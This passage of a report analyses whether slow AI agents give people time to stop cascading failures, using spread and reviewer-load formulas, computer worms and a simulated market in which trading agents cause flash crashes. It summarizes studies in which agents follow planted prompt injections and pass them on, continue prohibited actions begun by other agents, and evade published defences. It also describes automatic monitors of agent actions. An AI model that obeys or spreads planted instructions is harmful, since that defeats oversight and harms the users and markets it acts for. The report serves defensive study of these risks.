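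An agent's schedule can delay its response much more than its latency does. In the pump case, agents check prices every five minutes and take 20 seconds per step. A given agent therefore sees a wrong price after 150 seconds on average and responds 20 seconds later, for a total of about 170 seconds. A model ten times as fast would reduce this total only to 152 seconds.

The average is misleading for a group of 300 customers. If their checks are spread evenly over the five minutes, one customer looks at the price list every second, and the first order arrives within about 21 seconds of the mistake. If they all check on the hour, nothing may happen for most of an hour, and then 300 orders arrive almost together. That delay helps only if somebody looks at the price list before the orders arrive.

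### How many agents are running

Robinhood, a US brokerage, announced in May 2026 that customers would be able to let AI agents trade shares for them. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) explains that the agent gets a separate account and can use only the money in it. A customer does not have to approve each trade. The Information reported that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July. By September, according to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood put the number at more than 150,000.

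An account doesn't necessarily have an active agent. Some customers may have opened one out of curiosity and put little money in it, and others may let their agent trade once a month. Critics of the latency argument still have reason to care about the total. If one piece of news prompted the agents in all 150,000 accounts to place a single order each within 20 seconds, Robinhood would receive an average of 7,500 orders per second, about five times the rate at which Knight Capital's faulty router traded. This is an extreme case, since every agent would have to watch the same news and decide to trade, but even a small fraction of that volume would be a lot of orders.

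According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions that month, or over 370 per second. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds.

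That is much slower than the steps in the table. The agents may have spent most of their time waiting for experiments or long programs to finish, and one "decision" in Anthropic's count may cover several steps. If the billion also includes agents on other platforms, each agent was even slower. Either way, agents that each decide less than once a minute can together make hundreds of decisions every second, too many for a person to read as they happen.

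Anthropic therefore uses an automatic monitor to check every action before the agent can carry it out, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 decisions in the month and nearly 700 a day. The check slows each agent slightly, and Anthropic can require it because all of the agents run on its own systems, unlike those in the pump case.

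## What the arithmetic says about slow steps, many agents and few reviewers

How much slow steps delay a failure depends on how it spreads. An error may pass down a line of agents, reach many agents at once, or multiply as each affected agent affects several more. A simple formula describes each case, and a fourth describes the load on the people who review the agents' work. In all four, t is the length of the decision cycle. The examples compare a cycle of 30 seconds with one of 240 seconds, which is roughly how long TradingAgents takes to make one decision.

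### One agent after another

If each agent has to wait for the one before it, a failure that needs h steps of t seconds each takes h × t seconds. Ten steps take 5 minutes at t = 30 and 40 minutes at t = 240. The latency argument is correct in this case, since agents that are eight times slower give people eight times as long to respond. If the agents take different amounts of time, the total is the sum of their times, and a bank that matches invoices with fixed code adds almost no time.

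But h can be small. The pump case reaches the first payment in only three steps (listing, ordering and paying), which take 90 seconds at the shorter cycle and 12 minutes at the longer one. The supplier's staff needed 15 minutes to stop their own agent, so they would be too late to prevent the first payment at either cycle length.

A longer chain also gives agents more chances to catch the error, which the formula ignores. If each agent has a one-in-ten chance of finding $12 absurd and stopping, the error survives three steps 73 per cent of the time and ten steps only 35 per cent. This assumes that each agent's chance of catching the error is independent of the others', but agents built on the same model might all miss it.

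### Many agents on one signal

When N agents read the same signal, they all act within one cycle of length t, at an average rate of N/t. The 400 agents in Wang and Saxena's simulated market together placed about 1.7 orders per second, which is slow by trading standards but was enough to crash the market.

Let M be the number of wrong orders the supplier can survive. If the customers' checks are spread evenly over the cycle, the M-th order arrives about M × t / N after the orders begin. Suppose the supplier can absorb 15 wrong cartons and has 300 customers, each ordering one carton. It reaches that limit in 1.5 seconds at the shorter cycle and 12 seconds at the longer one. Making every customer's agent eight times slower therefore gains the supplier 10.5 seconds, and a rule that holds the sixteenth order for approval would help far more.

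The burst formula overstates the danger where some agents read the signal and do nothing, or where the supplier's ordering system accepts only a few orders per second. It also assumes that all agents have the same cycle. When Wang and Saxena gave each simulated agent its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 per cent of runs instead of all runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97 per cent.

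### From each agent to several others

Suppose each affected agent affects R others in one cycle and then stops. The failure reaches R agents after one cycle, R² after two and Rⁿ after n. The number doubles when Rⁿ = 2, which gives

doubling time = t × ln 2 / ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the reproduction number R is below 1, the failure dies out however fast the agents are.

Wang and Saxena estimate R as k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader both follows a planted instruction and passes it on. According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread themselves among agents, spread tends to be exponential if each agent interacts with more than 1/p others, which is the same threshold as R = 1.

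Wang and Saxena take p from tests of *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads while working for its owner. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tried 169 such attacks on OpenClaw, an agent with access to its user's files, e-mail and chats. The attacks succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time when the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6 per cent when it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

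Now let ten agents read each message. With the more resistant model, R = 10 × 0.107 = 1.07, and at t = 30 seconds the number affected doubles about every 5 minutes. With the less resistant one, R = 2.96, and it doubles about every 2.6 minutes even at t = 240 seconds. The slower agents spread the failure about twice as fast. (The cycles are invented for the example and have nothing to do with the real speed of either model.)

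This is because R affects the speed of spread much more than t does when R is close to 1. The number affected doubles in ten cycles at R = 1.07 and in less than one at R = 2.96. To slow the second outbreak to the pace of the first only by adding latency, a company would have to double its agents' cycle again, from four minutes to about eight, which is 16 times the cycle in the first outbreak. If people need 15 minutes to respond, as in the pump case, the number affected grows about eightfold in that time in the first outbreak and nearly sixtyfold in the second.

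These are illustrations, since nobody measured either value of R in a real outbreak. The success rates come from tests of whether an agent follows a planted instruction, which is easier than following it and passing it on, so Wang and Saxena treat them as upper reference points for p.

The two rates are also averages over very different channels. In the e-mail tests, Claude Opus 4.6 followed 2 per cent of the planted instructions. In group chats, all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested followed every one. OpenClaw was presenting messages from anyone in the group to the model as though its own user had written them, so this was at least partly a fault in the software around the model. There were only 15 group-chat tests per model, but a message that ten agents read probably has more in common with a group chat than with a private e-mail. With ten readers, the rates give the following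 doubling times:

| Tests by Zhao and colleagues | Success rate | R | Doubling time at t = 30 s | Doubling time at t = 240 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0.2 | Dies out | Dies out |
| All channels, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 1.07 | 5 minutes | 41 minutes |
| E-mail, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 1.2 | 1.9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| All channels, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 2.96 | 19 seconds | 2.6 minutes |
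| Group chat, either model | 100% | 10 | 9 seconds | 1.2 minutes |

Within any row, slower agents spread the failure more slowly, in exact proportion to t. Defenders of the latency argument can fairly say that the worked example compares two different models, and that slowing either one would help. Critics answer that nobody choosing an agent holds everything else constant. Moving from private e-mail to a shared channel can change R from 0.2 to 10, and no plausible difference in latency would offset that.

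Even when R is above 1, an outbreak may die out by chance, because the first affected agent may affect nobody. Wang and Saxena calculate how often this happens with a *branching process*, a model in which each of the k readers is independently affected with probability p. With ten readers, a single affected agent starts a lasting outbreak 14 per cent of the time when p is 10.7 per cent and 97 per cent of the time when p is 29.6 per cent. At the lower rate, the 5-minute doubling time therefore describes a minority of cases, and most of the others end within a few cycles. With 20 readers, the chance of a lasting outbreak at that rate rises from 14 to 85 per cent.

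Injection rates are also the wrong measure for honest mistakes. Wang and Saxena distinguish infection from "propagation without compromise", in which agents work correctly on bad information and so pass on its effects. The customers' agents in the pump case don't have to be tricked into ordering at $12, so p may be close to 1 and R close to the number of readers.

### Agents that keep passing it on

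The doubling formula assumes that an affected agent passes the failure on during one cycle and then stops, as a purchasing agent that places one order would. An agent that stores a bad instruction in its memory may pass it on in every later cycle too. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading attacks, models this case. The number of affected agents grows by a factor of 1 + R per cycle instead of R, so the doubling time becomes t × ln 2 / ln(1 + R).

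This reverses the worked example. The 30-second agents with R = 1.07 now double in 29 seconds, while the 240-second agents with R = 2.96 take two minutes. So slower agents can spread a failure faster for some numbers and some kinds of agent, and anyone relying on this claim should specify which.

Latency also helps if people find and clean affected agents at a steady pace. Suppose an agent stays affected for ten minutes on average and keeps reaching new readers. With a 30-second cycle, it completes 20 cycles and affects about 21 other agents. With a 240-second cycle, it completes only 2.5 and affects about 7. That is still far above one, the level below which the failure would die out.

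How fast a failure spreads may also depend little on the model's speed. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates personal assistants that store planted instructions and copy them into documents that other people's assistants later read. These assistants act only when their users ask them to, for example to summarize a report, so a faster model would hardly speed up the spread.

### Three computer worms

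Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, provide a real-world test of the spread model. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm in January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a longer account, has enough detail to predict that doubling time.

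Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses, on average about 4,000 per second in the early phase. At least 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one attempt in 57,000 reached one. Each infected machine therefore caused 0.07 new infections per second, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. This is close to the observed 8.5 seconds, and the true number of vulnerable machines was probably higher, which would shorten the predicted time.

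The Slammer worm fits only the version of the model in which affected machines keep trying to infect others. If one attempt counts as a cycle, R was about 0.00002, so a worm that stopped after one attempt would have died out at once. Slammer spread because each infected machine made thousands of attempts per second. When a machine or agent stays affected, R has to include all the others it affects before somebody cleans it.

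An earlier worm, Code Red, gives the latency argument some historical support. To infect a machine, Code Red had to open a connection and wait for an answer, and the part of the program that was waiting could do nothing else. Moore and colleagues call it "latency-limited". The number of infected machines took 37 minutes to double. Slammer fitted into a single small packet that needed no answer, so only network capacity limited its spread. In principle, Code Red's author could have made up for the waiting by running many more attempts in parallel, but operating systems of the time limited how many were practical.

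Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer but infected more than 359,000 machines on 19 July 2001, several times Slammer's known total, because it had more vulnerable machines to infect and most of a day to reach them. If responders had waited an hour, the number of machines infected with Code Red would have roughly tripled, while Slammer needed less than an hour to finish spreading.

The Morris worm of 1988 is a much weaker test, because Wang and Saxena report only that it spread across the early internet "within hours". Still, that is the right order of magnitude for a fairly slow worm. If infections doubled every half hour, one infection would become about a thousand in five hours, after ten doublings.

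Many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, but the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines in the first ten minutes. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because it used a port that little else needed. Moore and colleagues observe that blocking a common service such as the web could have done more harm than the worm. A supplier faces the same problem if good and bad orders arrive through the same system.

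### Where the growth stops

No outbreak doubles forever. If Slammer had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. It slowed well before it had infected them all, because its copies clogged the networks they travelled on and increasingly hit machines that were already infected.

Spread also slows as fewer unaffected agents remain. If each affected agent passes the failure on only once, and all agents are equally likely to read any message, new cases start to decline once the unaffected share falls below 1/R. That happens after about 66 per cent of agents have been affected at R = 2.96, but after only 7 per cent at R = 1.07. The first few doublings can therefore be a poor guide to the eventual damage, and a low R limits the size of an outbreak as well as its speed.

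The average R can also understate how far a failure spreads, because real networks are uneven. In a hypothetical network of 100 firms, 99 have agents whose messages reach two others, one of them always a large wholesaler, and the wholesaler's messages reach all 99. The average firm has about three readers, so at p = 10.7 per cent the average R is 0.32, low enough that a failure should die out. But about one error in nine would affect the wholesaler's agent directly, and that agent would then pass it to ten or eleven firms in a single cycle. Wang and Saxena cite research on computer viruses showing that in networks dominated by a few very well-connected members, the threshold for lasting spread falls towards zero.

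Some agents stop by themselves before passing the failure on. At R = 1.07, one affected agent in 15 would have to stop to bring R below 1. At R = 2.96, two in three would. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by giving agents a task that another agent had already begun to carry out in a prohibited way. The four agent systems did the prohibited thing in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks, so at best they avoided it in 60 per cent of cases. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on, and they say that their results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

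Outside help has to be quick. *AgentWorm* models clean-up by assuming that people or software restore a fixed share of the affected agents in every cycle, and that restored agents can be affected again. With five contacts per agent and the success rates measured in that study, its formula implies that between a third and three fifths of all agents remain affected even if half of the affected agents are cleaned every cycle. If a cycle lasts 30 seconds, a team will need software to clean agents at that rate.

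### How many agents a reviewer can handle

Many companies would rather have people check risky actions before they cause harm. Let N agents each take one action per cycle, let q be the share of actions that a filter flags for review, let s be the seconds each review takes, and let c be the number of reviewers. The load on the reviewers is then

load = N × q × s / (t × c)

and it must stay below 1, or the backlog grows without end. With 1,200 agents, t = 30 seconds, q = 1 per cent and s = 60 seconds, a new flag arrives every 2.5 seconds and brings a minute of work. That keeps 24 people busy.

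The 1 per cent figure is plausible for quiet days. Zhao and colleagues put a filter between an agent and its tools, and in ordinary tasks it sent 8 of 899 actions (0.89 per cent) to a person. They expect the share to be higher where agents handle more sensitive resources.

Twenty-four reviewers is the bare minimum, because the load is then exactly 1, with no slack for a busy minute. Standard queueing formulas, which assume that flags arrive at random and reviews vary in length, give an average wait of about 47 seconds with 25 reviewers and under 2 seconds with 30. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses much the same load formula to estimate that supervising ten robots would take 9 to 31 per cent of one person's time, depending on the task. It adds that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

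Slower agents need far fewer reviewers. At t = 240 seconds, three are enough for the same 1,200 agents. But a failure that spreads across agents changes q, which the calculation treats as fixed. If a false price causes all 1,200 agents to do something the filter flags, 24 reviewers need 50 minutes to clear the queue, and three need 6 hours and 40 minutes. A company that employs fewer reviewers because its agents are slow will therefore take longer to clear the queue when many agents go wrong together.

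The effect of the backlog depends on what happens to flagged actions while they wait for review. If they stay on hold, the company loses time and perhaps some customers. If they go ahead after a time limit, reviewers will read about any harm only after it has happened.

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language-model agents existed. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called *fan-out*, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once:

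fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Neglect tolerance is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction effort is roughly how long a person needs to deal with it. An agent in the review example is flagged once every 3,000 seconds on average and then needs 60 seconds of review, so its fan-out is (3,000 + 60) / 60 = 51 agents per reviewer. The load formula gives 50 because it treats the agent as still working during the review.

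Tests with people have produced much lower numbers. A follow-up, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, used simulated robots searching an area. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight, a figure Olsen and Wood thought would depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve. Preliminary tests of *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising drones, found that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 5 to 51 seconds, which works out at roughly nine to twelve drones per pilot. Davenport's guess of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents per person is in the same range. The review example reaches 51 only because it assumes the filter leaves each agent alone for 50 minutes at a time.

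Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect tolerance, because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. The same is true of agents, but the simple robot in their example stops when it hits an obstacle and waits for instructions. When the supplier's agent misreads a cost sheet, nothing stops it, so it keeps selling seals at $12 a carton and nobody knows that it needs attention.

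The formula also overstates how much one supervisor can handle. Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, partly because a person has to remember what each one was doing. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the formula assumes an operator who moves neatly from one robot to the next and never responds to a false alarm. On a quiet day, most of the flags a reviewer sees may well be false alarms.

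*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that giving many robots the same command at once cuts the effort per robot and raises fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. A company can likewise use one switch to halt all of its own agents, which takes no longer for 1,200 agents than for ten. The supplier in the pump case has no such switch for its customers' agents.

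## Experiments with populations of agents

The burst formula in the previous section leaves out how agents affect one another while they act. In a market, agents that sell change the price that other agents see. Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade on bad news, then filled a simulated market with agents that trade the same way. Other researchers let agents talk or do business with one another directly, but mostly measured time in rounds of conversation rather than seconds.

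### How three models trade on bad news

Wang and Saxena tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. Each snapshot gave recent prices for one of three large US companies and described a holding of 300 shares that had either just been bought or was down 3 per cent. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold.

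DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but it often bought more if it had only just bought the shares. Luna can therefore help start a crash but won't deepen one already under way, while DeepSeek can do both.

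Changing the bad news or lengthening the prompt made little difference. Wang and Saxena replaced the investigation with a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation. They also tried a longer prompt in which analysts summarized the market and a risk manager urged the trader to protect capital. With every combination of news and prompt, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. TradingAgents spends much of its four minutes on discussions among such roles. The longer prompt only imitated such a discussion, but the results give little reason to expect that the extra time makes an agent more sceptical.

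Luna did hold in 318 of 324 decisions when shown two real hoaxes, the false AP report of 2013 and a false report from 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon, nearly always on the ground that the story needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90 per cent of theirs. In the AP test, Wang and Saxena had replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". When they put the name back, Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of decisions instead of 96 per cent, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It evidently remembered the event, which would not help it with a new hoax.

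### The simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single share that is really worth $100. The price changes every second:

price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

The price impact starts at $0.0004 per share. It rises by up to five times when the price has been volatile, to mimic how buyers withdrew as the market became volatile in 2010. Ordinary investors who know the share's true value also take part, buying 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100.

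With these settings, if someone sells F shares per second, the price falls until ordinary investors are buying at the same rate, at about F/80 dollars below $100. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes is 200 per second, so the price should fall by about $2.50, or 2.5 per cent. In the simulation it fell by 2.6 per cent.

Four hundred agents own 300 shares each, for the same total of 120,000 shares. Each agent decides every 240 seconds, the time Wang and Saxena measured for TradingAgents, and the agents start their cycles at different times. Each agent buys or sells with the probability measured for its model in the tests. The fake headline about the SEC appears ten minutes into the hour and reaches 14 in 15 agents, the same share as the published trading designs that read news.

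The agents' orders all arrive within one four-minute cycle, so they sell about 470 shares per second. By the rule of thumb, the price should fall by nearly $6. Its lowest point was on average $9.60 below $100, because each agent sold 300 shares at once and the price impact rose as the market became volatile. A seller with slightly more shares and ten minutes to sell them caused a fall about a quarter as deep.

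Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2 per cent of runs. The rate was 30 per cent with 150 agents, 92 per cent with 200, and 100 per cent with 300 or more. Luna and Gemini agents gave similar results. When there are few agents, the ordinary investors buy the shares almost as fast as the agents sell them. A supervisor who has seen 100 agents handle bad news safely could wrongly conclude that 300 would do the same.

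The number of agents needed to cause a crash grows roughly in proportion to the market's depth. A market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. That number is about 1 per cent of the accounts that Robinhood's customers had opened for agents by September 2026, though all 1,500 agents would have to hold the same share and make decisions like those of one model.

Wang and Saxena also checked that their table of probabilities was a fair substitute for a real model. They used Luna to make every agent's decisions in the ten minutes after the headline, which took about 10,000 calls. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, as it had with the table.

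### Four quiet minutes

Wang and Saxena trace one run with 400 DeepSeek agents. The headline appears at minute ten, and the price stays at $100 for the next four minutes while the agents deliberate. When their orders start to arrive, the price drops to about $91, then recovers within minutes as the ordinary investors buy. In runs like this one, the agents sell 63 per cent of their owners' shares at least 5 per cent below the true value.

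In the window formula, the agents' latency adds four minutes to T_irreversible. For someone who watches only the price, it also adds four minutes to T_detect, so the intervention window is the same length as if the agents had started selling at once.

Nobody in the simulation denies the story, but the company or the SEC could do so in the minutes before the first order arrives, and agents that had not yet decided might read the denial. When the AP's account was hacked, a denial took a few minutes, so one might arrive just in time or just too late.

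Once the selling starts, the agents' orders keep arriving for about four minutes. The steep decline in May 2010 lasted nearly the same time, four and a half minutes, even though the fastest traders that day were more than a million times quicker than these agents. In both cases the length of the fall depended on how long it took to sell all the shares. In 2010 this took many times longer than a high-frequency trade, while in the experiment it took about one decision cycle.

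### When slowness helped

In another experiment, a large seller outside the agent population starts the crash by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any agents, the price falls by 9.2 per cent. With 400 DeepSeek agents that decide every 240 seconds, it falls by 17.3 per cent. The fall is 24.6 per cent when they decide every 120 seconds and 35.9 per cent when they decide every 60 seconds.

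This is good evidence for the latency argument. DeepSeek agents sell when the price has fallen and they are losing money, and each sale lowers the price the others see. Faster agents can respond to one another's sales several times while the large seller is still active, and ordinary investors have less time to buy between those sales. In one run at the 240-second cycle, the agents' sales came only near the end of the five minutes and pushed the price from about $91 to $82.

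The agents' slowness limited the damage, but they still nearly doubled the size of the crash. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes became a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs, without any attacker or false story. The market otherwise absorbed that sale with only a minor fall. Luna agents had no effect on either sale, because they do not respond to price changes.

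The agents' timing mattered as much as their speed. Giving each agent its own cycle of one to ten minutes made headline crashes much rarer with 400 agents but hardly changed the result with 600. Separate cycles are probably more realistic, since real agents don't share a clock.

An agent can also spread out its own sales. With 200 agents, the headline caused a crash in about 90 per cent of runs when each agent sold everything at once, but in none when each divided its sale into four orders over one cycle. With 400 or more agents, the market crashed in every run either way.

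| Setting, with DeepSeek agents unless stated | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Depth of the outside crash, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions every 240 seconds | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
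| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Equal numbers of DeepSeek, Gemini and Luna agents | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

### Whether different agents behave differently

The experiments give mixed support to Tyler Cowen's prediction that a variety of models will make crashes less likely. Mixing the three models barely changed the headline crashes, because all three usually sell on the headline. But it made the outside crash shallower, because a third of the agents now followed Luna and ignored the price.

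Varying the agents' instructions helped more than varying their models. Wang and Saxena told some agents that they worked for a long-term saver, and others for a value investor, a retiree, a day trader or a momentum trader, who buys when prices rise and sells when they fall. The savers' and value investors' agents did not sell after the headline, and with 200 DeepSeek agents the share of runs that crashed dropped from over 90 per cent to 4 per cent. But the momentum traders' agents caused crashes among Luna agents, which had never amplified a fall in price when they all had a single prompt. With these five roles, 400 Luna agents turned the ten-minute sale into a crash every time.

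Other research cited by Wang and Saxena suggests that models from different companies are less independent than they look. In a comparison of more than 350 language models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

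Agents that think alike don't have to panic together, however. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, a preliminary paper, simulated a run on an investment fund. Of 50 investors with one share each, 30 could either take out $1 at once or wait for a possibly larger payment. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave early, so waiting becomes less attractive as more people leave:

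expected value of waiting = (N − n(1 + λ)) / (N − n) × expected return

Here N is the number of investors, n is the number who leave, and λ is the extra cost of selling assets in a hurry. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the expected return is $1.20. If nobody leaves, waiting is worth $1.20. If 29 of the 50 investors leave, waiting is worth (50 − 36.25) / 21 × 1.20, or about $0.79, so the remaining investors should leave too. Investors can therefore be acting sensibly whether they all stay or all leave.

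Anand and colleagues gave this choice to agents based on two small OpenAI models, 4o-mini and o3-mini. The agents generally stayed when the fund's prospects were strong. When hurried sales cost little, they came close to the best possible result, leaving early only when that was efficient. When hurried sales were expensive, all the models failed to settle on one choice for some middling prospects. The agents decided in rounds, so the experiment didn't measure speed, but a population of similar agents mostly stayed calm. The task was also clearer than reacting to a headline, because the prompt stated every payoff and the agents didn't have to judge whether the information was true.

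### A pause designed for faster crashes

US exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moves too far too quickly. In Wang and Saxena's model of this rule, the price can't move more than 5 per cent from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The pause never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. For example, if the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average falls to $96.80. The limit is 5 per cent below that, at $91.96, so the price falls by 8 per cent without reaching it. If the price fell to $92 within a few seconds, the average would still be close to $100 and the limit close to $95.

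The agents' slowness therefore helped keep the crash from triggering a safeguard that a faster crash would have triggered. The pause did start in the outside crash, about twice per run, and with 400 DeepSeek agents it reduced the depth of that crash from 17.3 to 12.9 per cent.

Wang and Saxena also tested a fast path, which blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal standard deviation within one minute. They compared it with two other controls. Hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent, and cap the number of shares it can hold. A source check prevents an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

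| Control, with 400 DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall after the headline | Deepest fall during the ten-minute sale | Deepest fall in the outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast path worked against all three shocks. Slow agents probably make this easier, because most of their orders have not yet arrived when the first ones move the price, and the halt blocks the rest. A person who noticed the same movement would have about four minutes to understand it and stop hundreds of agents. The combination of fast path and hard limits also worked when agents decided every 60 seconds, so it doesn't depend on agents being as slow as TradingAgents.

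Each broker can see the market price, so it can apply such a rule to its own customers' agents without contacting anyone else. That avoids the problem in the pump case, where the supplier had no way to reach its customers' systems. A customer could likewise set its purchasing software to reject any price that had fallen by more than half since the previous day. However, the simulation applies the fast path to every agent, so it doesn't test what happens if only some brokers adopt it.

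The source check had no effect in the other two shocks, where the agents were reacting to real prices. Even in the headline shock, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs when the check failed for half of 400 agents, for example because a second outlet had copied the first.

The fast path sometimes halts trading unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It halted Gemini agents 2.4 times because they trade more. A higher threshold reduced these false alarms. Halting trade could also trap investors in a share whose true value is falling, so Wang and Saxena tested a case in which it fell by 8 per cent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held their shares. With the fast path and hard limits, the price ended close to the new value.

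An automatic rule can also make a crash much worse. Many investors use a *stop-loss*, an order that sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. When every agent had one at 3 per cent, the price lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of selling triggered the next. Stop-loss orders go straight to the broker, so the fast path did not block them. The hard limits reduced the damage because, at the same 3 per cent threshold, they halted the agent's trading rather than selling its shares.

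### How far to trust the simulation

These results come from a preprint that simulates a deliberately simple market with one thinly traded share. The price recovers because the simulation includes investors who know the share is worth $100 and keep buying however frightening the news is. In the 2010 crash, many such buyers withdrew. Each agent sees only a price, its holding and perhaps a headline, and cannot search for a second report or ask its owner. An agent that used its four minutes to check the story might not sell at all.

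Some figures also depend on very few replies. Wang and Saxena had nine from each model for each combination of price change, headline and holding. When they resampled these replies, the share of runs in which the ten-minute sale became a crash ranged from 40 to 100 per cent with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0 to 100 per cent with 800 Gemini agents. The results for crashes set off by the headline are much more reliable, because DeepSeek and Gemini sold in response to it every time.

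The comparison between cycle lengths is also fairly reliable because it changes only one setting. But Wang and Saxena tested only cycles shorter than 240 seconds and the mixture of one to ten minutes. The rule of thumb suggests that if all 400 agents took an hour per decision, they would sell about 31 shares per second after the headline, and the price would fall by roughly 40 cents. A population that slow would probably be safe in this market, unless something made the agents act together.

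### Messages that spread between agents

In the simulated market, agents affect one another only through the price. In other settings, agents can also pass harmful instructions directly to one another. *Agent Smith* (2024), an early study by Gu and colleagues, simulated up to one million agents that could read images and chatted in pairs. One agent started with a manipulated image in its memory, and the image made it ignore its safety training. According to Wang and Saxena, the image reached almost all of the other agents.

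In each round, half of the agents ask a question and the other half answer, in random pairs. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, and let β be the chance that a carrier passes it on when it questions an agent without it. A given chat brings together a carrier that asks and a non-carrier that answers with probability c × (1 − c). There is one chat for every two agents, so the expected change in one round is

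increase in c = β/2 × c × (1 − c)

While carriers are still rare, their number grows by a factor of 1 + β/2 per round. This is the previous section's formula for agents that keep passing a failure on, with R = β/2. If every chat that can pass on the image does so (β = 1), the number of carriers grows by half each round, and the image spreads from one agent to half a million in about 34 rounds.

The words "exponentially fast" in the full title of *Agent Smith* refer to speed measured in rounds. If a round takes ten seconds, 34 rounds take less than six minutes. If each round takes four minutes because the agents are slower, 34 rounds take two and a quarter hours, and if agents talk to one another once a day, they take more than a month. The latency argument is therefore right that slower rounds mean more time when agents chat at a fixed pace. The model also implies that if every chat with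 a non-carrier passes on the image, the outbreak shrinks only if cleaning removes it from more than half of all carriers in each round.

Lee and Tiwari studied text instead of images in *Prompt Infection*, also from 2024. According to Wang and Saxena, an instruction planted in a team of agents made each agent repeat it to the next, and tagging the messages between agents reduced the spread. A company can tag every message within its own team, but when messages pass between companies, it has to rely on each receiver to treat them with suspicion.

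Both studies used models that are now old, but tests by Zhao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues showed that newer models still have the problem. Defences have also often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which such attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

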